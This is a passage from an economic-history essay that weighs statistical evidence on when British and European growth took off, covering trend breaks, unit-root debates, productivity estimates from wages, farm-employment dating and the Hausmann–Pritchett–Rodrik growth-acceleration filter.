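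This is not a serious objection to a takeoff, because the method can't reliably detect growth even in Victorian Britain. With the usual margin of two standard errors, its estimate of trend growth is never significantly above zero. The filter estimates the slope around each year mainly from nearby years, so ordinary fluctuations obscure the trend. A straight line fitted from 1822 to 1913 gives a more precise estimate because it uses ninety-one years to estimate a single slope, but that precision is valid only if the trend was straight and the effects of shocks faded.

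For that reason, the case for these breaks depends on whether shocks lasted. In the fitted model, about half of a shock remains after one year. Crafts and Mills tested each segment for a unit root and rejected it every time, with p-values of 0.01 or less. When they treated the whole period after 1663 as one segment, they could not reject a unit root (p = 0.92). This pattern fits Perron's warning about ignored breaks, but Christiano's reply also applies, because Crafts and Mills chose the segments after looking at the data. The result is most convincing for 1353–1663, where the test rejects a unit root very strongly and the segment covers three centuries, which leaves little scope for choosing convenient dates.

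### Total output and industry

Total output broke much earlier than output per head. Crafts and Mills found no trend in GDP or industrial output before the Black Death, and these rates afterwards:

| Trend growth per year, with 95% interval | After the Black Death | Until 1781 | After 1781 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −0.15% (−0.19 to −0.11), to 1476 | 0.60% (0.56 to 0.64) | 2.04% (2.00 to 2.08) |
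| Industrial output | −0.20% (−0.27 to −0.13), to 1446 | 0.67% (0.65 to 0.69) | 2.66% (2.61 to 2.71) |

The figures after 1781 are the best British evidence for a takeoff in Rostow's sense. GDP growth more than tripled and industrial output growth quadrupled, only two years before Rostow's starting date. For the next forty years, though, population growth absorbed most of the gain. It rose from 0.63 per cent a year in 1760–80 to 1.00 per cent in 1780–1801 and 1.43 per cent in 1801–30. Output therefore took off in the 1780s, but income per person did not.

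Industrial output per head was in between. Its trend grew by 0.15 per cent a year before 1663 (0.09 to 0.21), 0.63 per cent from then until 1822 (0.51 to 0.75) and 1.62 per cent afterwards (1.44 to 1.80). The Black Death raised its level by 30 per cent. Crafts and Mills found no significant slowdown in 1707, so the early eighteenth-century pause in income per head did not come from industry.

Estimates of industrial growth for the earliest period depend heavily on the model. In their 2016 working paper, Crafts and Mills estimated trend growth in total industrial output before 1446 at −0.34 per cent a year when they left out any effect of the Black Death. When they allowed for the Black Death, the estimate was −0.20 per cent. The estimates for later centuries did not change.

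After 1781, a curve fits total and industrial output better than a straight line. Crafts and Mills added squared and cubed terms to the trend, which let growth rise and fall smoothly. Their equation for industry implies that growth jumped from about 0.7 to nearly 2 per cent a year in 1781, then rose by another percentage point over six decades to a peak of 2.99 per cent in 1842 (2.43 to 3.55). Part of that increase was temporary. GDP growth peaked at 2.27 per cent in 1857 (1.93 to 2.61). For income per head, the extra terms made no difference, and a straight line with a break in 1822 was good enough.

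### Faster growth or permanent shocks?

All of this assumes that an industrial revolution is a rise in trend growth. In the 1990s, David Greasley and Les Oxley proposed defining it instead by whether shocks to output persist. In *Structural change and unit root testing* (1994), they found that the index of industrial output from 1700 to 1913 had a unit root, meaning that shocks had lasting effects. When they divided the series into three phases, shocks faded before 1780 and after 1851 but persisted in between, and they identified this middle phase as the Industrial Revolution.

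The idea makes some economic sense. The effects of a bad harvest or a trade slump fade, but a new spinning machine raises output permanently, so a period with many inventions should have more lasting shocks. Greasley and Oxley (1996) added in *Technological Epochs and British Industrial Production, 1700-1992* that shocks to industrial output were more persistent during the Industrial Revolution than in the twentieth century. Their criterion has the advantage of not depending on how much growth counts as revolutionary.

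Crafts and Mills objected that the essential feature of the Industrial Revolution was a substantial rise in trend growth, whether or not the effects of shocks became permanent. They also thought Greasley and Oxley had tested the unit root against the wrong alternative. If growth was rising steadily between 1780 and 1851, the true trend was a curve, and fitting a straight line could make passing shocks look permanent, just as ignoring a break can. When Crafts and Mills used a curved trend in 1994, they rejected the unit root.

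Neither side persuaded the other. Crafts and Mills (1997), in *Endogenous Innovation, Trend Growth, and the British Industrial Revolution*, called the challenge "interesting but ultimately unconvincing". Greasley and Oxley (1997), in *Endogenous Growth, Trend Output, and the Industrial Revolution*, defended their division into epochs as a simple model that helps make sense of a complicated period, though they accepted that any such model is an approximation.

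The newer industrial series reproduces the finding that started the argument. With a straight trend, the test rejects a unit root for 1852–1913 but not for 1782–1851 (p = 0.22). Over the whole of 1782–1913, replacing the straight trend with a cubic one moves the test statistic from −3.35 to −5.90, much further towards rejection. But a more flexible trend always leaves shorter deviations, so the statistic for the cubic trend has to meet a stricter critical value. Failing to reject a unit root in seventy years of data is also weak evidence that there was one.

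The medieval results are a bigger problem for Greasley and Oxley. In the same tests, industrial output also appears to have a unit root, meaning that shocks have lasting effects, before the Black Death and in the century after it, when output was stagnant or shrinking. If lasting shocks were enough to define an industrial revolution, that century would count as one. Persistence may indicate what kind of shocks hit an economy, but a takeoff requires sustained growth, and a series can have permanent shocks without growing.

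### How many industries accelerated?

National totals cannot show whether growth came from a few industries or from most of them. Crafts thought that cotton alone might account for half of all productivity gains in manufacturing. On this view, cotton and iron were modern industries in an otherwise traditional economy, which explains why dramatic inventions had so little effect on national income.

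Pereira tested it on individual industries, using Vogelsang's test for a break in a trend at an unknown date. If growth was confined to cotton and iron, only those industries should have a break before 1800, and most others should break after 1830. If growth was general, most industries should have breaks in both half-centuries. These are some of the results for 1750–1800:

| Industry | Date of break | Growth before (% per year) | Growth after (% per year) |
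|---|---|---|---|
| Woollen cloth | 1773 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Paper | 1777 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Cotton yarn | 1781 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| Linens | 1781 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Tin | 1783 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Copper ore | 1787 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Iron | 1790 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| Building | 1792 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Cotton goods | 1792 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| Sugar | 1797 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| Malt | 1798 | 0.05 | −3.7 |

Of the fifteen industries listed for this period, only coal and copper had no break in growth. Eleven grew faster after their breaks, and eight of those were unrelated to cotton or iron. Between 1800 and 1850 the breaks were spread throughout, with a slight cluster after 1830. Growth rose in only 16 of 29 industries, and some of the earlier leaders had begun to slow down.

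At the 5 per cent level, chance would produce three or four false breaks in Pereira's 68 tests, far fewer than the tests found. Even the gradualists' own Crafts–Harley index has a significant break in 1773, after which its growth rises from 0.7 to 1.7 per cent a year. These results contradict the claim that nothing changed outside two industries.

But a statistically significant break can be small. Growth rose by 0.3 percentage points in paper and 0.2 in tin, compared with almost 5 in cotton yarn and more than 6 in iron. Gradualists can accept that many industries sped up a little and still maintain that cotton and iron accounted for most of the overall acceleration. Testing that claim would require multiplying each industry's acceleration by its share of output, which these tests do not do.

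The data and the method also have limits. Most of the series come from Hoffmann, and some of the underlying figures are old and have since been replaced, although weighting is not a problem for a single industry. The test can find only one break, so Pereira had to divide the century in 1800. It also allows breaks very close to the end of a sample. Sugar's growth of 8.4 per cent and the apparent jump in linens to 9 per cent a year after 1847 each rest on three years of data. Some breaks may instead reflect recovery from war. Exports went from no growth to 5.3 per cent a year after 1781, when the American War of Independence was nearly over, and Pereira concedes that recovery from the Napoleonic Wars may explain some of the breaks after 1800. The paper also gives two dates for the break in producer goods, 1807 in the text and 1841 in the table.

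The economic historian Peter Temin had used trade evidence to reach the same conclusion as Pereira. Britain went on exporting paper, soap, woollens and many other traditional goods, which suggests that those industries were also becoming more productive. If productivity had risen only in cotton and iron, Britain should have specialised in them and imported its other manufactures.

Harley and Crafts replied in 2000 with a model of the whole economy in which exports from traditional industries rise even though productivity in those industries does not. A fast-growing population needed more imported food, and Britain had to export more to pay for it. Foreign customers also had no close substitutes for many British goods. The model shows that Temin's inference doesn't necessarily hold, but it assumes that traditional industries made no progress, so it can't show that they made none. Together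 with Pereira's breaks, the exports are reasonable evidence that improvement was widespread, if very uneven.

### What national figures can miss

In 1990, Berg and Hudson made the broadest case against the gradualists. They argued that the new estimates had wide margins of error, left out some of the most inventive parts of the economy and, even if accurate, could not rule out a revolution.

They present substantial evidence of errors. Sector weights depended on tables of occupations whose compiler warned of errors of up to 60 per cent for large groups. Those tables came mainly from burial records, which contain little information about the work of women and children, although both were a large and growing part of the manufacturing workforce. The industrial sample omitted several industries, including food processing, metal wares, chemicals, engineering and furniture. New products, which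 start out expensive and quickly become cheap, and improvements in quality are also hard to measure in national accounts.

These errors affect growth to different degrees. Crafts used estimates of coal output for 1750–1815 that were 14 to 24 per cent below a rival set. If the gap had narrowed from 24 to 14 per cent over the whole period, annual growth in coal output would have changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Missing workers distort estimates of productivity and sector weights more than estimates of a particular industry's output.

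The omitted industries could matter more, but they would have needed to grow remarkably fast. Crafts and Harley have industry growing by 1.96 per cent a year in 1780–1801. To bring it up to Deane and Cole's 3.4 per cent, the 44 per cent of industry without data would have to have grown 3.3 percentage points a year faster than Crafts and Harley assumed:

(3.4 − 1.96) / 0.44 = 3.3

A few new trades may have managed this, but it is hard to believe that nearly half of British industry did. The gradualists have the stronger argument about the pace of national growth.

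Berg and Hudson make a stronger case when they question how much a national total can show. Their example is woollen cloth, whose output rose by 150 per cent over the eighteenth century, less than 1 per cent a year. Yorkshire's share of the industry rose from about 20 to about 60 per cent over the same period. Its output must therefore have grown to seven and a half times its earlier level, or by about 2 per cent a year, while output in the rest of the country rose by only a quarter. The national series shows almost nothing of the changes Yorkshire made to its products, credit and methods of organising work.

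They also reject the distinction between modern and traditional industries on which the gradualist account depends. Cotton manufacturers ran steam-powered spinning mills while also employing many handloom weavers who worked at home. Artisans in the woollen trade jointly built mills for some stages of their work. If the two sectors depended on each other in this way, cotton's share of productivity growth does not measure how narrow the change was.

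Finally, Berg and Hudson think that a change in trend growth is the wrong thing to look for. Early machines broke down and soon became obsolete, and workers had to learn new skills, so rapid technological change could hold productivity back for decades. They cite evidence that patenting accelerated about forty years before productivity did. Because a takeoff is by definition a change in growth, this lag does not show that income took off in the 1780s. It does affect how to interpret the 1822 break in the income series. With a lag of forty years, the inventions behind the break would date from the 1780s, and the break would mark when the Industrial Revolution began to raise income growth, decades after it had started.

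## Does the dating hold for other measures and other countries?

If the breaks in the British income series in the 1660s and the 1820s were real, they should also appear in other measures, such as productivity or the kind of work people did. Neighbouring countries should show a similar break, or there should be some reason they don't. Researchers have made several of these checks, and their dates for the start of growth range from the Black Death to the twentieth century.

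### Productivity as a shift in the demand for labour

Bouscasse and colleagues avoided output estimates altogether. They used the real wages of unskilled building workers and the size of the English population, both averaged by decade from the 1250s to the 1860s. With land fixed, more workers mean a lower wage, so in logarithms

w = φ + a − α × n

where w is the real wage, n is population, a is productivity and φ is a constant. On a chart with population along the bottom and wages up the side, this is a downward-sloping line, the labour demand curve. A plague moves the economy along the line. Better techniques raise the whole line, so that the same number of workers earn more.

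To estimate the slope, Bouscasse and colleagues needed a change in population that productivity did not cause. They used the Black Death and got 0.70. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at pre-plague levels. The calculation assumes that nothing else changed wages much in those decades.

Given the slope, we can calculate productivity from each decade's wage and population. Suppose that population grows by half and the real wage stays the same. On the old line, the wage would have fallen by 25 per cent, so productivity must have risen by 1.5^0.7 − 1, or 33 per cent. The method can therefore find progress between 1730 and 1800, when English wages fell slightly while population grew fast.

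Bouscasse and colleagues then separated passing fluctuations in productivity from lasting changes, and let its average growth rate change twice. They fixed the second change at 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution, while the first could come in any decade from 1550 to 1800. The most probable date for the first change is 1600. The probability stays high for the next two decades and is low before 1590 and after 1650. Average productivity growth before the first change is zero.

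The method gives a 59 per cent probability that the break came before 1640, and so before the English Civil War. It gives a 73 per cent probability that the break came before 1680, and so before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which some economists credit with securing property rights and starting growth. But the method assumes that a break happened and that each decade was equally likely in advance, so a date before 1680 started at 50 per cent. The rise to 73 per cent means that the data favour a break before 1680 over a later one by 2.7 to 1, which is fairly weak evidence.

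Bouscasse and colleagues ran a more convincing check by imposing other dates between 1550 and 1760 for the first break, which hardly changed the estimated path of productivity. Productivity growth also did not jump after either political upheaval. In the simplest version of the model, it was 3.2 per cent a decade in 1600–40, 4.2 per cent in 1640–80 and 4.5 per cent in 1680–1810. So productivity very probably rose during the seventeenth century, although the decade when the rise began is uncertain.

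### How the model changes the size of the breaks

The same wage and population data can imply a modest or an enormous acceleration in 1810, depending on the version of the model. The table gives productivity growth in per cent per decade for three versions, with 95 per cent intervals.

| Version | Before the first break | Between the breaks | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 (−1 to 2) | 4 (2 to 10) | 19 (17 to 22) |
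| With capital added | 0 (−1 to 1) | 3 (1 to 5) | 16 (11 to 20) |
| With capital, and land losing importance after 1760 | 0 (−1 to 1) | 2 (1 to 4) | 5 (3 to 8) |

Adding capital lowers the rates a little, because tools, buildings and drained fields now account for some of what was counted as productivity in the first version. Land makes a much bigger difference. The English population grew by 10.4 per cent a decade between 1740 and 1860. On a line with a slope of 0.70, that growth would lower wages by about 7 per cent a decade. Wages rose after 1800, so productivity must have grown very fast to more than offset this effect. In the third version, the slope has flattened to about 0.45 by 1860. The same population growth then lowers wages by only about 4 per cent a decade, so less productivity growth is needed to explain the rise in wages.

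The evidence for the flatter slope is that land rents rose only modestly after 1760 while labour and capital multiplied. Rents would be expected to rise more if production still depended on land as heavily as before.

In the first version, productivity growth rose almost fivefold in 1810. In the third, it rose from 2 to 5 per cent a decade, a difference of only about two standard errors. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that the release from dependence on land can be called productivity growth or structural change, depending on how detailed a model one wants. Whether productivity took off around 1810 therefore depends partly on how that release is classified.

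Something similar could be true of the break around 1600. The model holds the importance of land constant until 1760 because the capital figures start only then. But coal's share of energy use in England and Wales rose from 11 per cent in 1560 to 50 per cent in 1700, according to estimates that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce. If coal was already easing the shortage of land, the model counts the gain as productivity.

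The estimates also changed between drafts. The paper first circulated in March 2021. In a March 2023 draft, Bouscasse and colleagues placed the industrial shift at 1760 instead of 1810 and reported growth of 3 per cent a decade before it and 6 per cent after it. They estimated that productivity in 1850 was about 130 per cent above its 1500 level. By the September 2024 revision, they had lowered the growth rates to 2 and 5 per cent, and in the published version they estimated the gain since 1500 at 95 per cent.

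Much of the difference seems to come from how the two versions treat the number of days worked per year. The 2023 draft counted changes in days worked as changes in the supply of labour, while the published baseline assumes that days stayed constant. If people worked more days and the daily wage did not fall, productivity must have risen more than it would have with constant days. When the published model lets days vary, its rates are again 3 and 6 per cent. Growth starts in 1600 in every version, but allowing for changes in days worked, which are among the least certain facts about the period, can raise the estimate of later growth by half.

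### Why Clark's series shows no growth

Gregory Clark, whose wage series Bouscasse and colleagues used, had earlier built the most complete productivity series for England. It contains no lasting takeoff at all, since productivity in the mid-nineteenth century is no higher than in the fifteenth. Clark worked from the prices of land, capital and labour:

growth of productivity = land's share × growth of rents + capital's share × growth of the return on capital + labour's share × growth of wages

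with everything in real terms. The idea is that all output becomes someone's income. If an acre, a unit of capital and a day's work all earn more than they used to, the same inputs must be producing more.

Clark was uneasy about the result. He remarked that unless the swings in the series were measurement error, they implied "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the preindustrial economy. Robert Allen estimated farming productivity for only a few individual years, and his estimates rise by 162 per cent between 1500 and 1850.

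Bouscasse and colleagues examined the series and found several causes. Clark's 2010 version contained a mistake that lowered measured productivity by 22 per cent between the 1540s and the 1550s, which Clark corrected in 2016. Rents are a larger problem, because medieval tenants and landlords had complicated obligations to each other that a single price cannot capture. Between 1250 and 1500, real rents fall by 32 per cent in Clark's 2010 series and rise by 45 per cent in the 2016 one. If land had a weight of 0.3, that revision alone would raise measured productivity growth over the period by about 25 per cent. Clark also had few records of input quantities, and assumed, for instance, that every worker worked 300 days a year in every century.

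Bouscasse and colleagues left out rents before 1760 and inferred them from their model instead of finding better records. This removes a noisy series, but also evidence that might have contradicted their estimates. The choice explains much of their disagreement with Clark about the years after 1600. Their series is still the better guide, because wages and population are among the best-recorded quantities of the period and Clark's own revisions show how unreliable the early rents are.

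### Dating the transition from farm employment

Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2026), in *Agricultural Employment and the Economic Transition from Malthus to Solow*, dispense with historical data almost entirely. They argue that recent figures on farm work are enough to date the end of stagnation. Their model is the simple two-technology one described earlier, in which people leave farms once a second technology without land becomes worth using. From then on, the share of workers in farming falls by a constant percentage each year. If h is the share in some recent year t, the transition began in

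year t − ln(h) / (growth rate of h)

A country with 5 per cent of its workers on farms in 2000, and a share falling by 3 per cent a year, would have started in 1900.

The calculation uses no income figures, so income can be used to test the dates it produces. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke made two checks in the longer paper behind the article. The first was whether income growth was higher after the date than before, and rising. It was in both Britain and the United States. This test is easy to pass, because British growth was so much higher in the later nineteenth century than in the eighteenth that a date some decades earlier or later might also have passed.

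The second, harder check is whether the gap between current growth and its long-run rate closes at the same pace as the farm share declines, as it does in the model. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke estimated both speeds and found that they were close, with 97.9 per cent of the British gap remaining after a year according to farm employment and 99.7 per cent according to income. Because small differences compound over time, the table converts their estimates into half-lives, the time it takes for half the gap to close.

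| Country | Start of transition | Half-life from farm employment | Half-life from income |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1812 | 33 years | 231 years |
| United States | 1875 | 22 years | 30 years |
| Japan | 1874 | 28 years | 29 years |
| Italy | 1880 | 27 years | 29 years |
| France | 1889 | 27 years | 17 years |
| Germany | 1908 | 20 years | 6 years |

The two half-lives match very closely for Japan and Italy and reasonably well for the United States, but hardly at all for Britain and Germany.

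Some of the dates are hard to accept too. Belgium's is 1900 and Germany's is 1908, although Rostow had both countries finishing their take-offs by 1873, and Germany was a major industrial power well before the First World War. France shows how a date can come out too late. In 1900 about 41 per cent of its workers were on farms, almost the same as in the United States. By 1954 the share had fallen to 9 per cent in the United States but only to 26 per cent in France. The French share fell by about 0.8 per cent a year over that period, compared with 2.5 per cent a year since 1991. Projecting the slower rate back from 1900 would put the start of the French transition in the 1790s, nearly a century before the date in the table. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke call the French share an anomaly and say that their dates may be a few decades late for some countries.

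The British date is also too late, given how early England's farm share began to fall, so these dates are more safely treated as the latest plausible start. They are most useful for countries with no long income series, such as India (1965) and China (1977). The method works only if the farm share is falling. For countries where it rose between 1991 and 2022, such as Angola and Ecuador, the formula puts the start of the transition in the future, and Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke left them out.

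### Breaks in six countries

Income estimates for Western Europe go back almost as far as England's. In *War, pandemics, and modern economic growth in Europe*, Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero (2022) searched for breaks in income per head in six countries from around 1300 to 2019. They used Bai and Perron's method, allowed each segment its own level and slope, and set the minimum segment length at 8 to 12 per cent of the series, or roughly 55 to 90 years.

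Their British results are an independent check on the breaks that Crafts and Mills chose by eye. The automatic search also finds that growth rose, slowed and rose again:

| Change in trend growth | Date chosen by eye | Date found by the search | Growth afterwards, according to the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rise | 1663 | 1628 | 0.77% a year |
| Slowdown | 1707 | 1708 | 0.33% a year |
| Second rise | 1822 | 1834 | 0.99% a year |

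The growth rates are close to those of Crafts and Mills, and the two dates for the slowdown are a year apart, but the first rise comes 35 years earlier than theirs and the second 12 years later. The 95 per cent intervals from the search for those two breaks are 1626–29 and 1833–35, and neither includes the corresponding Crafts and Mills date.

Intervals this narrow are probably wrong. Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero also measured how long shocks lasted in each segment, on a scale where 0 means they fade quickly and 1 or more means they are permanent. Britain scores 0.68 for 1709–1834 and 0.72 for 1835–1919. The standard break test assumes a stationary series, but a series that scores 0.5 or more is not stationary. Their estimates of persistence therefore cast doubt on the precision of their dates. Two different methods have now found the broad pattern, so it is more believable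 than any single year.

On the continent, the clearest change came in the nineteenth century. For each country, the table shows the start of the first new trend after 1800 with growth well above zero, next to the date based on farm employment.

| Country | New trend begins | Growth before (% per year) | Growth after (% per year) | Date from farm employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1807 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1861 |
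| Spain | 1815 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 1920 |
| France | 1816 | −0.03 | 1.28 | 1889 |
| Sweden | 1830 | −0.16 | 1.06 | 1851 |
| United Kingdom | 1835 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 1812 |
| Italy | 1874 | −0.01 | 0.83 | 1880 |

Britain, the first industrial nation, has only the fifth-earliest break of the six countries, partly because it was already growing and a moderate speed-up took longer to stand out. A break date marks when a country's own growth changed, so it is a poor measure of which country led. The order by farm employment, with Britain first and Spain last, looks much more like the usual history of industrialisation, although the individual dates are doubtful.

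France and Sweden come closest to moving from stagnation to growth. Each went from a flat or slightly falling trend to growth of more than 1 per cent a year. The Dutch case needs more caution because the break falls almost exactly at 1807, when the figures switch from covering only the province of Holland to covering the whole country.

In several countries, the largest acceleration came in the twentieth century, not the nineteenth. In Britain, growth rose by 0.66 percentage points in 1835 and by 1.08 points in 1920. The largest increases in the Netherlands, Spain and Italy came in 1950, 1962 and 1953 respectively, when growth in each country passed 2 per cent a year. Defining a takeoff as the largest break in a series would therefore place it in the twentieth century for all four countries.

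#### Wars and plagues

Many of the breaks cluster in 1340–60, 1430–60, 1520–70, 1620–50, 1800–30 and the decades around the two world wars. Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero connect them with the Black Death and later plagues, and with wars from the Hundred Years' War to the Napoleonic Wars. They add that they can show only a coincidence in time.

The coincidence with war is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Europe was so often at war. The Hundred Years' War, the Dutch war of independence, the War of the Spanish Succession and the Napoleonic Wars take up 235 of the 479 years from 1337 to 1815, so a date chosen at random from that period would fall within one of them about half the time. Individual cases can still be persuasive. For example, Spanish income per head shrank by 0.58 per cent a year between 1573 and 1635, about 30 per cent in all, while the Crown taxed its towns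 ever more heavily to pay for wars in Europe.

The case for the plague is stronger, since a break appears around the Black Death in all five countries whose data begin before it. But trend growth afterwards was positive in Britain and Italy and negative in Spain (−0.33 per cent a year) and Sweden (−0.23 per cent). Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero suggest that Spain and Sweden were frontier economies, with plenty of land and few people, so survivors gained little from extra land. In Spain, the loss of people also upset a fragile balance between labour and resources. The Spanish case limits the method that Bouscasse and colleagues used for England. Population and incomes fell together in Spain, so dividing one change by the other would give a labour demand curve that slopes upward instead of downward.

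### Goldstone's efflorescences

Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero found growth reversals, or long phases of falling trend income, in all of these countries except Britain and the Netherlands. They combine those two into a "North Sea Area" and date the origins of modern growth to the years after the Black Death. On their figures, the region's income per head grew by 0.29 per cent a year in 1348–1427, 0.11 per cent in 1428–1679, 0.25 per cent in 1680–1808 and 1 per cent after that.

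This is a generous reading. In the first of these periods the region's population was shrinking by 0.4 per cent a year, so a Malthusian would expect the rise in income. In the next period, income rose by about a third over 252 years.

Jack Goldstone, a historical sociologist, thinks that such averages hide how growth happened. Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, proposed a category between stagnation and modern growth. An efflorescence is a burst of a few decades in which new techniques and wider trade raise both population and income per head. Growth stops once the new methods have spread. The society usually keeps its higher income for generations, so an efflorescence appears in an income series as a level shift spread over several decades. Examples include Song China, Renaissance Italy and the Dutch Golden Age. In Goldstone's view, the West differed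 after 1800 because its growth was based on engines that ran on fossil fuels and on experimental science used by educated craftsmen and entrepreneurs.

Goldstone's *Dating the Great Divergence* (2021) applied the idea to the new Dutch and British accounts. In Holland, income per head rose by 56 per cent between the 1540s and the 1590s, or 0.9 per cent a year, while population grew by 37 per cent. Services expanded from 48 to 65 per cent of output within about two decades. Income per head then stopped growing, and in 1800–07 it was only 4.4 per cent above its 1590s level.

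Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero took their early Dutch figures from the same reconstruction, yet they report positive growth in every period. Their method helps to explain the difference. The shortest segment their settings allow in the Dutch series is about 54 years, so a fifty-year burst cannot appear separately and becomes part of a trend of 0.24 per cent a year from 1348 to 1576. Each segment also has its own starting level, so income can drop between two trend lines without either sloping downwards. From the 1590s to 1806, their Dutch trends add up to a rise of about 40 per cent, ten times the rise in Goldstone's figures. The absence of reversals in the Netherlands may therefore be partly due to how they fitted the lines, and Goldstone has the better case on Holland.

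The dating is less clear for England. Goldstone points out that almost all of its growth before 1750 came in two half-centuries when population fell, 1350–1400 (0.57 per cent a year) and 1650–1700 (0.79 per cent). Without them, income per head in 1750 would have been only 12 per cent higher than in the 1270s, or about 0.03 per cent growth a year. Goldstone attributes the second spurt to a one-time boom in exports of lighter woollen cloth, helped by a slight fall in population.

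Leaving out the two best periods will make almost any uneven series look flat, so the 12 per cent proves less than it seems to. The falling population is a better argument, because it could explain the gains without lasting progress. But if that were the explanation, England should have lost the gains of 1650–1700 when its population recovered. Instead, income per head rose by 0.33 per cent a year from 1709 to 1834, while the population grew by 0.79 per cent a year. Holland had no comparable combination after the 1590s. Goldstone accepts that Britain combined the two kinds of growth after 1700, but sees no sustained strong growth in income before 1750 and perhaps none before 1800, so much of the disagreement is about what counts as "strong".

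### Do the datings describe one event?

The English dates fall into two groups. In the first, productivity began to rise around 1600, the farm share of employment started falling at about the same time, and income per head sped up in 1628 or 1663. These dates come from partly separate records, so their rough agreement is good evidence that something changed in the seventeenth century. Clark's productivity series is the main exception. The second group includes the dates for total output (1781), the projection from farm employment (1812) and income per head (1822 or 1834). The 1810 productivity break doesn't belong in the comparison because Bouscasse and colleagues chose that date themselves.

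Within each group, the measures need not turn upward in the same decade, since they track different parts of the process. Population growth can absorb the gains from better techniques for a long time. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity grew for two centuries before real wages clearly did. Dates for the start of growth based on productivity and on wages can therefore differ by 200 years without either being wrong. Productivity can also grow steadily while incomes grow unevenly, although the model assumes one average rate of productivity growth from the first break to 1810, which makes a steady result more likely.

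The two groups seem to reflect different events. In the seventeenth century, England's productivity went from no measurable growth to 2 per cent a decade, a rate at which it would take about 350 years to double. In the nineteenth century, output per person began to grow by about 1 per cent a year, even though the population was growing fast. Neither event fits the usual picture of a takeoff very well, because the first began only slow growth and the second was a large acceleration in an economy that was already growing.

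France and Sweden, where income had been flat or falling, fit the idea of a takeoff better. Their growth passed 1 per cent a year within a generation of Waterloo. Recovery from the wars could explain the first few years in France, but probably not a trend that lasted until 1938. Gerschenkron's explanation for sudden growth in latecomers may apply, since both countries could borrow machines and methods that Britain had spent decades developing. If so, the sharpest breaks in the European record are evidence of how quickly existing industrial methods could spread, but provide little evidence of how quickly people invented them.

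## How long must faster growth last before it counts?

The French growth trend that began in 1816 lasted for more than a century. Researchers who study growth since 1950 cannot require a trend that long, so they set a minimum growth rate and a minimum number of years. These choices largely determine how many accelerations they find, and British growth after 1822 would not meet most of their criteria.

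### The eight-year filter

The most widely used rule comes from Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*. They measure growth over eight years by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of income per head:

log y(t+i) = a + g(t, t+7) × i, for i = 0, 1, … 7

The slope g(t, t+7) is the growth rate. Because the line uses all eight values, an odd first or last year matters less than it would in a compound average. A growth acceleration begins in year t if three conditions hold:

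1. g(t, t+7) is at least 3.5 per cent a year.
2. g(t, t+7) − g(t−7, t) is at least 2 percentage points.
3. y(t+7) is at least as high as income per head in any year up to t.

The first condition excludes countries that improve but still grow slowly, such as one whose growth rises from −2 to 1 per cent a year. The second excludes countries that were already growing fast. The third excludes simple recoveries. If a war cuts income by 30 per cent and income then grows by 4 per cent a year, it is still 8 per cent below its old peak after seven years.

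Often several neighbouring years meet all three conditions. For each eligible year, Hausmann and his co-authors fit a trend that bends in that year, and they choose the year with the highest F-statistic. They use the statistic only to date the acceleration, and they don't use a significance test to decide whether there was one. A country can have a second acceleration if it starts more than five years after the first.

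They applied this filter to 110 countries and found 83 accelerations that began between 1957 and 1992. Sixty countries had at least one, and 23 of those had two. Dividing 83 by the 3,097 cases in which an acceleration could have begun gives a chance of 2.7 per cent a year, or about 25 per cent a decade. Growth rose by 4.7 percentage points in the average acceleration, enough to leave output almost 40 per cent higher at the end of the acceleration than it would otherwise have been.

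The number of accelerations depends heavily on the length of the period used. Five-year periods give 125 accelerations and ten-year periods only 37. The growth threshold matters less, since lowering it to 3 per cent gives 90 accelerations and raising it to 4 per cent gives 68. Hausmann and colleagues call their choices "defensible, but admittedly arbitrary".

### What happened after the eight years

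For 69 of the accelerations, the data continued long enough to measure growth over roughly the next ten years. The table sorts these cases by growth before and after the eight fast years.

| Growth afterwards | Below 0% before | 0–2% before | 2% or more before | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0% | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| 0–2% | 3 | 9 | 4 | 16 |
| 2% or more | 7 | 18 | 12 | 37 |

Almost half of the accelerations therefore faded or reversed. Of the 37 that Hausmann and colleagues call sustained, 12 began in countries that were already growing by at least 2 per cent a year. In Japan's 1958 acceleration, for example, growth rose from 5.8 to 9.0 per cent. In the other 25, growth went from slow or negative to fast and stayed at 2 per cent or more.

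Even these 25 are not all takeoffs. They include the United States in 1961, when growth rose from 0.9 to 3.9 per cent, although the country had long been on its steady modern trend. Eight years of slow growth is too short a period to show that an economy was stagnating.

Nigeria's acceleration of 1957 is another example. Xu (2011), in *Good Estimation or Good Luck?*, a London School of Economics dissertation, reran the filter on newer data and added a mirror-image definition of a growth collapse. The acceleration again counted as sustained even though a collapse began in 1962, apparently because a second boom from 1967 lifted the later average above 2 per cent. Two more collapses followed, in 1975 and 1980. A ten-year average can therefore hide the kind of reversal it is supposed to detect.

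Xu also calculated how well growth in one eight-year period predicts growth in the next. The correlation was 0.17 in one dataset and 0.28 in the other, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Eight years of fast growth are therefore weak evidence that growth will stay fast for the next eight.

### Britain under two rules

Crafts and Mills put British trend growth at 0.27 per cent a year before 1822 and 1.03 per cent afterwards. The new rate is less than a third of the 3.5 per cent that the filter requires, and the increase of 0.76 points is well short of the required 2 points. The change in trend therefore fails the filter, although a short nineteenth-century boom might have passed it.

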